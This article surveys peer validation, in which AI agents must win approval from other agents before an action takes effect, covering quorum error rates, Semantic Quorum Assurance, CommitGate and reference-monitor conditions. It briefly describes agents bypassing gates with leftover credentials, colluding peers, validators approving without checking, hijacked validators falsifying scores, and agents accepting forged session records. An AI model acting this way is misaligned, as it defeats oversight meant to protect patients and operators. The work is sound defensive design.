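# Peer validation of agent actions: can neighbouring AI agents enforce a shared ethical rule before an action takes effect?

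## What peer validation is and what it assumes

In a system of AI agents that uses peer validation, an agent may carry out a consequential action only if enough other agents have first checked the action against the rules they all share and approved it. The idea draws on research into norms for multi-agent systems and on fault-tolerant computing. It became a practical engineering question once companies began to let language models operate databases, payment systems and mailboxes. Much of its appeal is speed, because a person who has to approve every step soon becomes a bottleneck. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale.

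### The parts of the system

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions. IMDA notes that nobody has settled on an exact definition, but that agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. Most new ones run on a language model and act through tools, which are interfaces to other software. Some tools only read. Others write: they change a customer database, make a payment, delete a file. The effect of an executed action on anything outside the agent is a state change, and a delivered message counts as one, because the recipient now has something that the sender cannot take back. (Singapore has since issued version 1.5 of its framework, which gives more space to multi-agent risks, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).)

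Peer validation takes place after an agent chooses an action but before the action changes any state. An action that an agent has requested but not yet taken is a proposal. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how teams of agents handle protected data, calls the point at which a proposal becomes an executed action the "action boundary". It logs proposals and executed actions separately to distinguish what a model attempted from what the system did. A gate is the component that holds a proposal at this boundary until it has the required approvals. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) places control at the same point, where an agent produces an irreversible side effect, and leaves the agent's planning alone. A gate can also do more than approve or reject a proposal. In *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), a candidate action can be sent back for revision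 or referred to a higher authority.

Suppose five agents run a clinic's systems, one each for patient records, appointments, pharmacy orders, correspondence and billing. An insurer has queried some claims, and the billing agent proposes to send it the records of forty patients. The shared rule, which every agent is meant to apply to every proposal, is that no patient's records go to an insurer without that patient's consent. This rule is invented for the example and does not represent any particular country's law. The other four agents are the billing agent's peers, because they must judge the proposal. A peer with a direct link to the proposer is also its neighbour. All four peers are neighbours in a clinic this small, but only a handful would be in a hospital group with several hundred agents. The gate releases the message once three of the four peers have approved it, so the quorum is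 three approvals.

### Preventing a violation and punishing one

Long before anyone built agents on language models, researchers distinguished two methods of making artificial agents follow rules. Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, call the first regimentation, in which the system makes violations impossible. A chess program that accepts only legal moves regiments the rules of chess. They call the second enforcement, which leaves violations possible and reacts to them afterwards, as a referee does in a match.

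In one of their examples, a rule forbids a transplant organisation from using racial data when it allocates organs. A second rule tells an inspector to make random checks every two months, and a third fines any hospital where the inspector finds a breach. This scheme may well deter breaches, but by the time the fine arrives, the organ has already been transplanted. Similarly, in the clinic, the insurer has read forty files by the time anyone penalises the billing agent. Whether peers can enforce a rule before an action takes effect is therefore a question about regimentation, and evidence that agents can detect and punish each other's misconduct does not answer it.

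Most of the older work on control by peers is about punishment. *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order* (Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues, 2007) describes a setting close to that of peer validation, in which agents have neighbours and common rules, and no central authority supervises behaviour. A second layer of controller agents watches the messages that pass between the working agents. When a controller sees a breach in a message that has already been sent, it lowers the offender's reputation, and other agents may then refuse to deal with the offender. The system uses reputation rather than fines because a fine requires some way to make an autonomous agent pay.

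Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, classify enforcement by who applies the norm (a central institution, other agents, or the agent itself) and by whether the system blocks violations or attaches consequences to them. Peer validation combines control by other agents with blocking. This combination is fairly unfamiliar, since Yan and colleagues associate blocking mainly with central institutions and treat sanctions as the natural instrument of agents who supervise each other. The nearest precursor of the gate that Grossi and colleagues describe is the "governor" in a framework called AMELI. It lets through only an agent's allowed activities, but it belongs to the institution and is not a peer of the agent.

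Prevention also has drawbacks. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) observes that regimenting all actions is often difficult or impossible. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service in which the deliverer must wait while the addressee opens the parcel and confirms nothing is broken. No damaged parcel would count as delivered, but the post would be very slow. They expect most institutions to regiment a small number of norms and enforce the rest, which seems sensible for agents too. The clinic needs a check that can block records before they are sent, but probably doesn't need one for the order of tomorrow's appointments.

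Another problem is that rules have exceptions. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. If the clinic's rule covered every recipient, a strict gate would withhold an unconscious patient's records from an emergency ward that asked for them. Better checking would not fix this, because the peers would have applied the rule correctly and the fault would lie in the rule itself.

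### Debate between agents

Peer validation differs from multi-agent debate, a technique that *Minority Sentinel* (2026) credits to Du and colleagues. In debate, as *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes it, several agents answer the same question and give their reasons. In each later round, every agent receives the others' responses and answers again. The majority answer after the last round becomes the final one. Nothing in this procedure holds an action back, so the clinic's agents could debate the forty files and conclude that the rule forbids the transfer, and the billing agent could still send them. He and Yu (2026) make this objection in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, a proposal for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. They argue that debate produces criticism but no artefact that a gate could verify and a system could enforce.

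Debate is less certain to improve an answer than its early reception suggested. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the discussion from the final vote and found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the gains on seven language benchmarks. In their mathematical model, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after another round equals its current value. Discussion in this model therefore changes opinions without making them more correct on average, unless something biases the updates towards correction. *Minority Sentinel* adds that agents in a debate tend to give up correct judgments and go along with the majority. A designer can let peers confer before they vote, but the gate is still what blocks the action. At the clinic, conferring may lead the one peer that noticed the missing consent to drop its objection.

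### Two kinds of error, and how they combine

A gate can make two kinds of error: approving a proposal that breaks the shared rule (an unsafe approval) or blocking one that respects it (a false rejection). He and Yu report unsafe approvals as a share of all unsafe proposals and false rejections as a share of all safe ones. Both figures are necessary because a gate that blocks everything would have no unsafe approvals but would be useless.

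Zhang and colleagues build this into their scoring. Each of their test units pairs a forbidden use of some data with a permitted use that the task requires. Let D be 1 if the forbidden use goes through and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if the permitted use is completed and 0 otherwise. The score is C = (1 − D)A, so the system earns a point only if it prevents the forbidden use and completes the permitted one. A reviewer that recognised only whether content was sensitive withheld most of the forbidden values but never scored, because it did not let the permitted ones through. Tying the check to the particular item and enforcing the result in ordinary deterministic code brought the score to roughly 99% on their constructed scenarios. The clinic has the same problem when one patient has consented, another has not, and their files look alike. A peer that objects to any use of "medical data" would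 block the use that the first patient consented to as well as the forbidden one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four peers wrongly approves 10% of forbidden proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of permitted ones, and that their mistakes are independent. With a quorum of three, an unsafe approval requires at least three peers to be wrong about the same forbidden proposal, which happens in about 0.4% of such cases. A false rejection requires at least two peers to be wrong, which happens for about 5% of permitted proposals. Both rates are lower than a single peer's 10%. A larger quorum reduces unsafe approvals but increases false rejections. If the clinic requires unanimity, the rates become 0.01% and 34%, respectively.

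All of this assumes that the peers' errors are independent. Correlated error is the tendency of several peers to misjudge the same cases. He and Yu define it with the ordinary correlation coefficient. For each proposal, F is 1 if a given peer gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, and the correlation between two peers is the covariance of their F values divided by the product of the standard deviations. At a correlation of zero, one peer's mistake does not help predict the other's, while at one, the two are wrong on exactly the same proposals. If every pair of the clinic's four peers had a correlation of one, both error rates would return to 10% whatever the quorum, because four checks would be equivalent to one.

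### The argument and its five premises

The case for peer validation can now take the form of an argument.

1. The action cannot take effect without the peers' approval.
2. A peer can tell beforehand whether the action would break the shared rule.
3. The peers can reach a joint verdict although some of them are faulty.
4. They do not all err on the same cases.
5. They check honestly and with effort.

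If all five premises hold, an action that breaks the rule will seldom take effect and an action that respects it will usually go through. When the checkers are language models, we can only make this claim about rates. Any one premise can fail while the other four hold, and in the clinic each failure is enough to send the files to the insurer.

The first assumption is that the gate mediates every operation that changes anything. If the billing agent still has a password for the outgoing mail server from before the gate was installed, it can mail the files even after all four peers examine the proposal and correctly reject it. Zhang and colleagues observed a milder version of this failure in their experiments. Under one targeted attack, a reviewing model detected the protected value but the disclosure still happened, whereas code that deleted the value before execution removed the disclosures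 they had observed. He and Yu offer a proof that no change can pass their gate without valid approvals, but the proof relies on this same assumption.

Even if the gate is sound, the peers may be unable to tell whether a proposed action complies with the rule. For example, a patient may have signed a form that releases "billing information" when nobody has specified whether that includes a diagnosis. Grossi and colleagues point out that norms are full of such open-textured terms, including "personal data", and that an institution has to spell out what counts before it can implement the norm. Even when the terms are clear, the peers may lack a fact they need. If the patient withdrew consent by telephone this morning and the note is in a system that no peer can read, all four peers would be guessing when they vote, however conscientious they are.

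The third premise matters most where no single party counts the votes. Suppose three of four peers judge in good faith, with two voting to send the files and one voting against. The fourth is a Byzantine node, meaning a participant that may behave arbitrarily, including by telling different peers different lies. It reports an approval to the appointments agent and a rejection to the records agent. The appointments agent now counts three approvals and the records agent counts two. Both have followed the procedure, and whether the files are sent depends on whose count reaches the gate. Fault-tolerant computing has remedies, but they require extra participants (the classical bound is 3f+1 participants in total to tolerate f faulty ones). These remedies ensure only agreement, so, as He and Yu point out, a consensus protocol will faithfully replicate a command that deletes a database's only usable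 backups.

Without the fourth premise, a unanimous vote can be worthless. For example, four peers running on the same model could all mistake the patient's signed acknowledgement of the clinic's privacy notice for consent to the transfer. The log would still show that the proposal passed unanimously.

The fifth premise covers peers that could have caught the violation and did not. A peer checks "honestly" if its verdict reports the result of a check it actually made, which need not imply anything about the agent's inner life. Training that rewards the clinic's agents for fast throughput might produce peers that approve actions without opening the consent file. Two agents might also collude by routinely approving each other's proposals. The older literature mostly assumed that enforcers would be honest. Grizard and colleagues stipulated that the controllers are trustworthy and are deployed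 by a trusted third party. Grossi and colleagues reasoned that nobody needs to check enforcement agents because designers program their own. They added in a footnote that this assumption might become obsolete once institutions hired outside agents to do the enforcing, as a clinic does when it buys its five agents from three vendors.

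## Designs that have been proposed and tested

*Law-governed interaction* (Minsky and Ungureanu, 2000) addresses large systems that organisations assemble from independently built parts. The makers of these parts have little reason to trust each other's software to follow a common policy, so something has to enforce it. A clinic that buys its agents from three vendors has the same problem. The usual solution was to pass every message through a central coordinator. Minsky and Ungureanu objected that a coordinator becomes a bottleneck as the group grows, and that the whole system depends on it not failing.

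### A controller beside each agent

Their alternative gives each agent its own controller, a trusted program that sits between the agent and the network. Every controller has the same law. When an agent sends a message, its controller receives it first, works out what the law prescribes, and does that. The controller may forward the message, change it, or do nothing, in which case the message is not delivered. If it forwards the message, the recipient's controller applies the law again on arrival.

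A ruling depends only on the event and the "control state", a small record that the controller keeps about its own agent and that the agent cannot edit. In Minsky and Ungureanu's running example, the law protects a database from overload. Each client has a budget, each query uses one unit of it, and clients may give part of their budget to their peers. Each controller can enforce this without information about what any other client is doing.

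This prevents violations without a central judge, which is a large part of what peer validation is meant to do. But the controller only applies a fixed function to local facts. In the clinic, the billing agent's controller could stop the forty files only if earlier messages had already written each patient's consent, or lack of it, into its control state. It could not ask the records agent for an opinion. A controller also isn't really a peer, since its only work is checking. Minsky and Ungureanu limited the paper to inadvertent violations, such as those caused by a bug or by ignorance of the law, and dealt with malicious ones elsewhere. Nobody has to send messages under the law, although clients of a database that answers only lawful queries have little choice.

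Grizard and colleagues also put a controller beside each agent, but theirs only watches and reports. Their simulation gives some idea of how long an agent can keep breaking a rule under this design. Fifty agents, each with between two and five neighbours, shared files over a network, and the rule required them to pass on each other's search queries. All of them complied for five cycles, then one began to ignore about half the queries. Its reputation started at 0.8, fell by 0.02 with each breach and rose by 0.01 with each query it passed on. Neighbours cut off any agent whose reputation fell below 0.5. They began to cut off the offender around the ninth cycle, and by the twelfth no agent was handling its queries.

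The punishment worked, but only after several cycles in which nothing stopped the breaches. Because two rewards cancel one penalty, an agent could also ignore one query in three and, on average, keep its reputation indefinitely.

The simulation also shows a general limit of gates. Its rule requires agents to act, but a gate can only block actions that agents propose. If an agent ignores a query, its peers have no proposal to check. Peer validation therefore suits prohibitions much better than duties. For example, the clinic's gate can keep files from the insurer, but it cannot make the correspondence agent send a patient a notice that the clinic owes her.

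### How Semantic Quorum Assurance works

Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu's design for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, blocks an action until language models acting as judges have voted on it. In one of their examples, an agent has to free disk space. It finds a nearly full backup volume with a directory called "active", takes this to mean backups in progress, and decides to delete the contents. The directory in fact holds the database's only restore points. Ordinary access control allows the command because it is well formed and the agent has permission to run it.

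Under the new design, the agent cannot run the command itself. It submits an execution contract, a structured request that names the resources, the operations and the invariants, which are conditions that must still hold afterwards. In He and Yu's sample contract, the agent requests permission to delete old backup files, and an invariant is meant to ensure that active restore points survive. As written, however, the invariant counts storage volumes, so it would still hold if the agent deleted every file on the last volume. Someone therefore has to judge the request as well as its stated conditions. The agent must also attach an evidence chain, a signed record of what it observed, which tools it ran and what reasons it gave. A cryptographic hash ties this record to the contract.

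The control plane, the central software that manages the infrastructure, then computes a consequence score R between 0 and 1:

base = max(B × P, γI, λD)

R = 1 − (1 − base)(1 − ηU)

B is the share of the infrastructure that the change affects, P the privilege it needs, I its irreversibility and D the sensitivity of the data. U measures uncertainty and rises when the evidence is short, stale or incomplete. The operator sets the scaling factors γ, λ and η. Taking the maximum keeps one grave danger from disappearing in an average. For the clinic's forty files, B × P might be only 0.01, but nobody can recall a file once the insurer has it, so I is 1. If γ and λ are both 0.8, the base score is 0.8. If the evidence also lacks the consent forms, so that U is 0.5, and η is 0.4, then R rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. (The values are invented.)

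A higher score leads to a larger panel and stricter rules. The control plane picks the panel from a register of validators, each of which has a model family, a set of data it may read, a weight that reflects its record in the field, and an "archetype", which is a role given in its prompt, such as security auditor or database administrator. The control plane adds one validator at a time, ranking candidates first by weight, then by how much diversity they add and whether they fill a required role. It skips any candidate whose errors correlate too strongly with those of a member already chosen. If no acceptable panel exists, the system rejects the contract or escalates it. The procedure is deterministic, so the gate can rerun it later to detect whether anyone has substituted more favourable validators.

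Each validator works in a sandbox without network access and cannot change the infrastructure. It reads the contract, the evidence and a copy of the relevant system state that the control plane has fetched. It returns a signed record containing a vote to approve or reject, an assurance score between 0 and 1, and a rationale. The control plane is supposed to calibrate the score against the validator's past performance rather than rely on the model's own confidence. But He and Yu also discuss a hijacked validator that falsifies its score, so it is not entirely clear whether the validator or the control plane determines the final score.

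The votes must then satisfy what He and Yu call the quorum predicate, which has six conditions:

1. The panel is exactly the one that the selection procedure produces.
2. No two members have an estimated error correlation above a limit, and the limit falls as R rises.
3. The weighted approvals reach a threshold that rises with R.
4. No member whose role carries a veto has rejected the contract with an assurance score at or above a set level.
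5. Every signature is valid.
6. Every vote refers to the same contract, the same evidence and the current version of the system's state, so that an old approval cannot be reused.

The weighted-approval condition is

Σ 1[vᵢ = +1] · wᵢ · cᵢ ≥ τ(R)

where vᵢ is validator i's vote, wᵢ its weight, cᵢ its assurance score and τ(R) the threshold. The bracketed term equals 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. A rejection therefore subtracts nothing from the total. Suppose that four validators have a weight of 1 each, that three approve with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and that the backup specialist rejects with a score of 0.7. The total is 2.6, which passes a threshold of 2.5 despite the objection. If the backup specialist has a veto that takes effect at 0.6, the contract fails. A good deal thus depends on whether somebody foresaw which roles would need a veto.

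Finally, the execution gate rechecks the whole record, including the choice of panel, and confirms that the proposer has permission and that no administrator has frozen the system. In the prototype, the gate connects to Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. Kubernetes lets an outside program refuse a request before the change is stored, and the gate runs at that point.

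Even with a sound gate, validators can approve an unsafe contract by mistake. He and Yu call this the residual risk, which is the combined probability of every pattern of validator mistakes that would meet the approval threshold without triggering a veto. The design alone doesn't determine this probability, so it has to be estimated from data.

### What happened when He and Yu tested it

He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates: 180 on Kubernetes, 160 on databases and 160 on access permissions and network security. They labelled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios to calibrate the weights, thresholds and correlation estimates, and held out the other 400 for testing. The main results exclude the 30 ambiguous scenarios in the held-out set. Each of the remaining 370 ran under five random seeds, for a total of 1,850 trials.

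| Method | What judged the proposal | Unsafe approvals (95% interval) | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static policy | Fixed rules applied to the structured request | 34.7% (30.5–38.9) | 2.1% |
| Self-check | The proposing agent, prompted to look for violations | 18.5% (15.7–21.6) | 8.7% |
| Single-model quorum | Several copies of one compact model | 21.0% (17.8–24.5) | 6.8% |
| Full design | A mixed panel with roles, weights and vetoes | 0.3% (0.0–0.8) | 3.1% |

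There were 600 trials on unsafe scenarios, so the full design's 0.3% means about two unsafe approvals, compared with 111 when the agent checked its own work. The full design also rejected fewer safe proposals than the self-check did. Adding more copies of the same judge did not help. The single-model quorum had as many members as the full design and the same schedule of thresholds, but it approved slightly more unsafe proposals than one agent checking itself.

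He and Yu intended the single-model quorum to separate the effect of panel size from that of mixing model families, but it only partly does so. They filled it with a compact, fast model, whereas the mixed panel could also draw on two frontier models from different providers. Some of the difference between 21.0% and 0.3% may therefore reflect better judges. They did not run a quorum of copies of one frontier model, which would have been a fairer comparison.

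He and Yu also removed parts of the full design one at a time, in what they call preliminary ablations. Unsafe approvals rose to 2.1% without the assurance weighting, to 3.7% without vetoes and to 6.9% without the diversity requirements. Replacing the specialised roles with generic ones had a larger effect, raising unsafe approvals to 14.8% and false rejections to 15.1%. Apparently it matters a great deal that each judge knows what to look for. But He and Yu wrote both the roles and the hazards, and the two match closely. For example, the panel includes a backup and recovery reviewer, and one of the standard unsafe scenarios is the deletion of the only backup. A panel might perform more like the generic one if it faced a danger its prompts didn't mention.

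In a further experiment, He and Yu examined what happens when validators make the same mistakes. They resampled the recorded outcomes using a statistical model that varied the correlation between validators' errors and kept the decision rule fixed.

| Error correlation | Unsafe approvals, full design | Unsafe approvals, single-model quorum | False rejections, full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 3.0% |
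| 0.25 | 0.4% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.75 | 2.6% | 18.8% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% | 4.1% |

Unsafe approvals under the full design rise slowly at first and then steeply as the validators' errors become more correlated. Even at a correlation of one, the full design does much better than the single-model quorum. Stronger models and the voting rule probably account for this, since no errors are independent at that point. The single-model quorum had the same rate of unsafe approvals in the main test as in the simulation at full correlation, which suggests that its members made almost all their errors together. The full design's rate of 0.3% in the main test falls between its simulated rates at correlations of 0 and 0.25, so the mixed panel's errors were close to independent if the simulation is a fair guide.

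He and Yu do not publish the correlations they estimated for the mixed panel, and there is reason to doubt that all of them were low. Of the 400 held-out contracts, 164 went to panels of two, 147 to panels of four and 89 to panels of seven. The prototype had only four classes of model, so a panel of seven had to use at least one class twice. He and Yu by default treat validators from the same family as highly, perhaps perfectly, correlated unless calibration data justify a lower figure. The panels of seven judged the most consequential contracts, for which the correlation limit is strictest. Any evidence that their members erred independently had to come from the 100 calibration scenarios, of which only 30 were unsafe, across three domains. Broader measurements of how far language models from different makers share their errors are discussed later.

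The scenarios are probably the greatest weakness. Ninety-six of the unsafe ones are generalised from public incident patterns, but the names, logs and configurations are synthetic. He and Yu acknowledge that templates may miss rare interactions between services. They do not report keeping any template out of the calibration set, so a held-out case may differ from a calibration case only in its details.

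A deterministic test labelled each scenario from its state, proposed change, invariants and evidence, and two of the authors then checked the labels. Ordinary code with the same information could therefore, in principle, have settled most of these cases. The static policy did badly partly because it was not given the evidence, so its 34.7% shows how fixed rules perform without context, not the best that code could do.

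All the rules in the test were operational: keep a usable backup, don't open an administrative port to the whole internet, don't grant unlimited privileges. Organisations might reasonably disagree about how much risk to accept, but they can usually establish whether a backup exists. The test contains no questions of a different kind, such as whether a patient's signature amounts to consent. The ambiguous scenarios come closest, because they omit facts that a careful judge would want, but the main figures exclude them.

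The validators are also peers only in a loose sense. Their only job is to judge, and they don't run databases or send invoices themselves. A trusted control plane chooses them, calibrates their scores, decides what part of the system's state they see and carries out the approved change. A validator without power to act can do little damage, but the test provides little evidence about agents that must judge each other while doing their own jobs.

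The added delay was modest for this kind of work. The median time to reach a verdict was 1.45 seconds for low-risk contracts, 2.36 seconds for medium-risk ones and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. The validators ran in parallel in sandboxes that were already warm. The average check cost about half a cent at low risk and eight cents at high risk. For comparison, He and Yu assumed rather than measured that a human reviewer would take 12 minutes at the median and two hours at the 99th percentile. They didn't measure how many unsafe proposals a person would approve, so the test can't show whether the panel is safer than human review.

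### Three other proposals

Other designs assign the checking differently. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, describe an earlier rule, for cloud systems, that can approve, reject or escalate a proposal. M M (2026), in *Quantum-Resilient Consensus Framework for Safe Critical Actions in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a disclosure on the Technical Disclosure Commons website, proposes a vote among the agents. Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, propose ETHOS, a global registry of agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger with no single owner.

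| Design | Who checks | Against what rule | What blocks the action | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve/reject/escalate rule, He and Yu | Seven evaluator functions in five classes, one of them a link to a human | Versioned policies, system state and risk limits | No temporary credential without approval | 10,000 synthetic requests |
| Quorum proposal, M M | A quorum of peer agents | Each peer's own reasoning, safety policies and simulations | No execution below the quorum threshold | No test in the abstract |
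| ETHOS, Chaffer and colleagues | Stakeholders who vote, and validators who stake tokens | Ethical and legal benchmarks, by risk tier | No check on each action; a breach can cost an agent its certificate or freeze its deployment | Nothing yet; a conceptual proposal |

The earlier rule by He and Yu lets an evaluator abstain, for example when it lacks a fact, which Semantic Quorum Assurance does not allow. The system rejects a request if an evaluator with veto power rejects it or if the number of rejections reaches a set limit. Otherwise, it approves the request if there are enough approvals and escalates it if there are not. Suppose the clinic needs three approvals and treats two rejections as final. If two peers approve the transfer, one without veto power rejects it, and one abstains because it cannot find the consent form, the system escalates the request because it is one approval short.

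In He and Yu's prototype, a panel of evaluators judged each request. Low-risk requests needed three approvals from at least two classes of evaluator, and high-risk requests needed four from at least three. The system blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe requests in the test, while a policy check alone let 336 through. If a single evaluator had decided instead of the panel, 61 of 200 cases with malformed evaluator output would have gone ahead.

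The perfect score is less impressive than it looks. He and Yu report that the system processed all 2,000 emergency requests, but they do not otherwise say how many of the 7,600 legitimate requests it rejected or escalated. The unsafe requests also contained faults that He and Yu had injected, such as stale data or a protected target, and that the evaluators were meant to catch. The evaluators were probably ordinary code and not language models, since the evaluation stage took 24 milliseconds on average. He and Yu say the result shows that the system enforces its configured rules, but does not show that the rules are right.

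ETHOS is the only one of these designs built explicitly around ethical standards, and its controls apply to the agent as a whole. An agent that meets benchmarks in areas such as privacy and bias receives a non-transferable digital certificate. Developers, regulators, ethicists and others vote on the standards and on whether to approve high-risk agents. Validators stake digital tokens, which they lose if they vouch for false information. If someone detects a breach, an automated contract can revoke the certificate and restrict further deployment.

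Chaffer and colleagues imagine a relief agent that sends supplies mainly to large cities, where delivery is cheap, and neglects small communities that are hard to reach. Under ETHOS, those affected could file a dispute, independent verifiers would examine the agent's records, and a contract might then fine the agent or change how it operates. All of this would happen after the supplies had gone to the cities. In Grossi and colleagues' terms, this is mostly enforcement, although licensing before deployment keeps some agents from acting at all. Chaffer and colleagues concede that the framework has not been validated empirically and suggest pilot programmes in industries such as finance.

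The proposal by M M comes closest to peer validation as defined here. An agent that wants to delete a production database, for instance, must first send the other agents a consensus request, and can proceed only if enough of them approve. But each peer judges by its own reasoning and policies, so the peers may not be applying a shared rule. If the clinic's three vendors have each written a different policy on medical records, their agents could all approve a transfer without any of them checking it against the clinic's own standard.

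The abstract also contains a cryptographic mistake. M M wants to authenticate every vote with digital signatures "based on CRYSTALS-Kyber", a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. But Kyber is used to establish a secret key shared by two parties, not to sign messages. A signature has to let a third party, such as an auditor, verify which peer cast a vote. A shared key can't do that, because either party could have used it to produce the message. CRYSTALS-Dilithium, from the same family, is a signature scheme and would work here. M M may have meant to include it by referring to "related" schemes, and using it would leave the voting procedure unchanged.

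## Whether an action can be made to wait for approval

A gate is useful only if the proposing agent cannot get around it. Computer security has had a standard for this since 1972, when a panel advising the US Air Force asked how one computer could hold secrets that some of its users were not cleared to read. Those users were allowed to log in, so a barrier around the machine would not stop a malicious one. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), recommended a "reference monitor", which checks every attempt to use a program, file or device against a list of what the user may do.

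### Anderson's three conditions

The mechanism that makes an action wait for approval must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Nobody can confirm the first two conditions if the mechanism is too large to examine. Anderson also noted that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same conditions. A billing agent that still has the old password for the clinic's mail server is such a program, so the clinic would have to show that the agent itself is safe, which the gate was supposed to make unnecessary.

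Anderson applied the conditions to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, even when acting for a user. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, the monitor would contain 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

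Suppose the clinic has no gate and only writes its consent rule into the billing agent's prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared AI agents with operating systems and concluded that rules written in a prompt meet none of Anderson's conditions. Nothing ensures that the model checks the rule before each action, and an agent may lose standing instructions when it condenses a long conversation to save space. The rule is also not tamper-proof, because the prompt, the user's request and the contents of any file the agent opens all reach the same model, which cannot reliably tell them apart. A sentence in an insurer's email can therefore compete with the clinic's rule. Finally, only the model could enforce the rule, and a language model is too large for anyone to test completely.

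Li and colleagues also tested three widely used coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that access checks were built into individual tools, so an agent could write a file through the command line after its file tool had blocked the write. All three agents also accepted a forged record in a saved session as a real message from the user. Forging such a record requires write access to the user's files, but an agent with that access could presumably forge an approval the same way.

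The peers have the same problem as the prompt. They are language models too, and too large to verify, so they cannot be the reference monitor however carefully four of them deliberate. The gate can be verified if it is a short program. For example, the core of *Agenra* (2026), which its developers proved correct in the proof language Lean, confirms that an approval exists and uses it up before a tool runs, but doesn't check whether the reviewer judged correctly. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitored system satisfies its contract whatever the language model proposes. Like He and Yu's proof, it assumes that every effect passes through the monitor, and also that the monitor reads each effect correctly. On those assumptions, a clinic could establish the first premise without knowing anything about its agents' judgment.

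### Between approval and execution

A gate can check for approval and still let the wrong action through, because things can change between the peers' verdict and the action. The billing agent could add a forty-first file after the vote, or a peer could withdraw its approval. A patient could also withdraw consent while the action and the approvals stay the same.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security advisories of this kind for three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code). In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. For example, a user approved a command whose dialog hid some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change. For example, a user approved running a script, and the product would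 still run it after someone had rewritten its contents. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so we can't use them to estimate how common the problem is, but they show that it occurs in real products.

One remedy is to bind the approval to the exact action with a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the input. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) does this for actions such as merging an agent's code change. A ledger records the reviewer's decision with a hash of the reviewed material. An adapter, the only component with the credential for the merge, checks the change against that hash before merging it. If the reviewer edits the change, the record contains hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter accepts only the result.

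A system has to decide which differences between proposals matter before it hashes them. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a design from the company Faramesh Labs, first converts each proposal to a standard form so that the order of fields in a request doesn't matter. In Fatmi's example, adding an extra space to the body of an email doesn't change the hash. Ignoring the space is harmless in an email but might not be in a password or a file path. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn about the same error when a system reuses old decisions. If the standard form is too broad, an approval can spread to a case that nobody reviewed.

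A hash does not stop an agent from using the same approval twice, so the approval should also be single-use and should expire. Even then, it may be out of date when the agent uses it. *Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) handles this with "reject-and-rerun". An agent may work for hours from a snapshot of the facts, but its result remains a proposal. When the agent submits it, a central service checks whether any of the policies, facts or software versions it depends on have changed. If any have, the service rejects the proposal and the agent starts again from current information. Other changes don't matter, so the service would reject the clinic's transfer if one of the forty patients had withdrawn consent, but not if another patient had.

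*Guarded Commits* is weaker here. Its adapter checks an approval against the policy and ledger as they stood when the transaction began. This makes the decision easy to reconstruct later, but the adapter could miss consent withdrawn during the transaction.

*Kairos* (2026) gives a more general reason for deciding late. A monitor that must release or refuse an effect immediately can enforce only rules whose violation is already visible in the events so far. If it can hold the effect and release it later, it can enforce more rules. It must then tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent may carry on as if the effect had happened. For instance, the clinic's billing agent might mark the insurer's query as answered.

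The last remedy is to refuse by default, so that a missing policy, a timeout or a crash leads to refusal. In Fatmi's tests on one laptop-class machine, all 200 cases with a timeout or an emergency stop ended in denial or deferral, and all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed. But when he was not deliberately attempting bypasses, he reports "coverage" of 0.9993. He defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid approval, so about seven attempts in 10,000 executed without one. Fatmi attributes these to faults and malformed requests that the test itself introduced, but a gate that refuses by default should have refused those too.

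### The CommitGate experiments

Santos-Grueiro tested a combination of these remedies under the name CommitGate. It applies what he calls commit-time authorization, which requires five things at the moment an action takes effect:

1. a live approval from someone entitled to give it
2. the facts on which the approval depended, still current
3. any earlier steps, completed
4. a match between the approved action and the one about to run
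5. an execution path that nobody has cancelled

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose the peers approve the transfer of the forty files when the clinic's consent register is at version 7. A patient then withdraws consent, and the register moves to version 8. The peers approve the same transfer again by mistake, notice the withdrawal and revoke their second approval, but nobody cancels the first. A gate that checked separately for a live approval and for a claim that names the current register would find the live approval from the first round and the claim from the revoked second one. CommitGate rejects this combination because the parts come from different approvals. A quorum has more parts to mix up, so the gate in Semantic Quorum Assurance requires every vote to cite the same contract, evidence and state.

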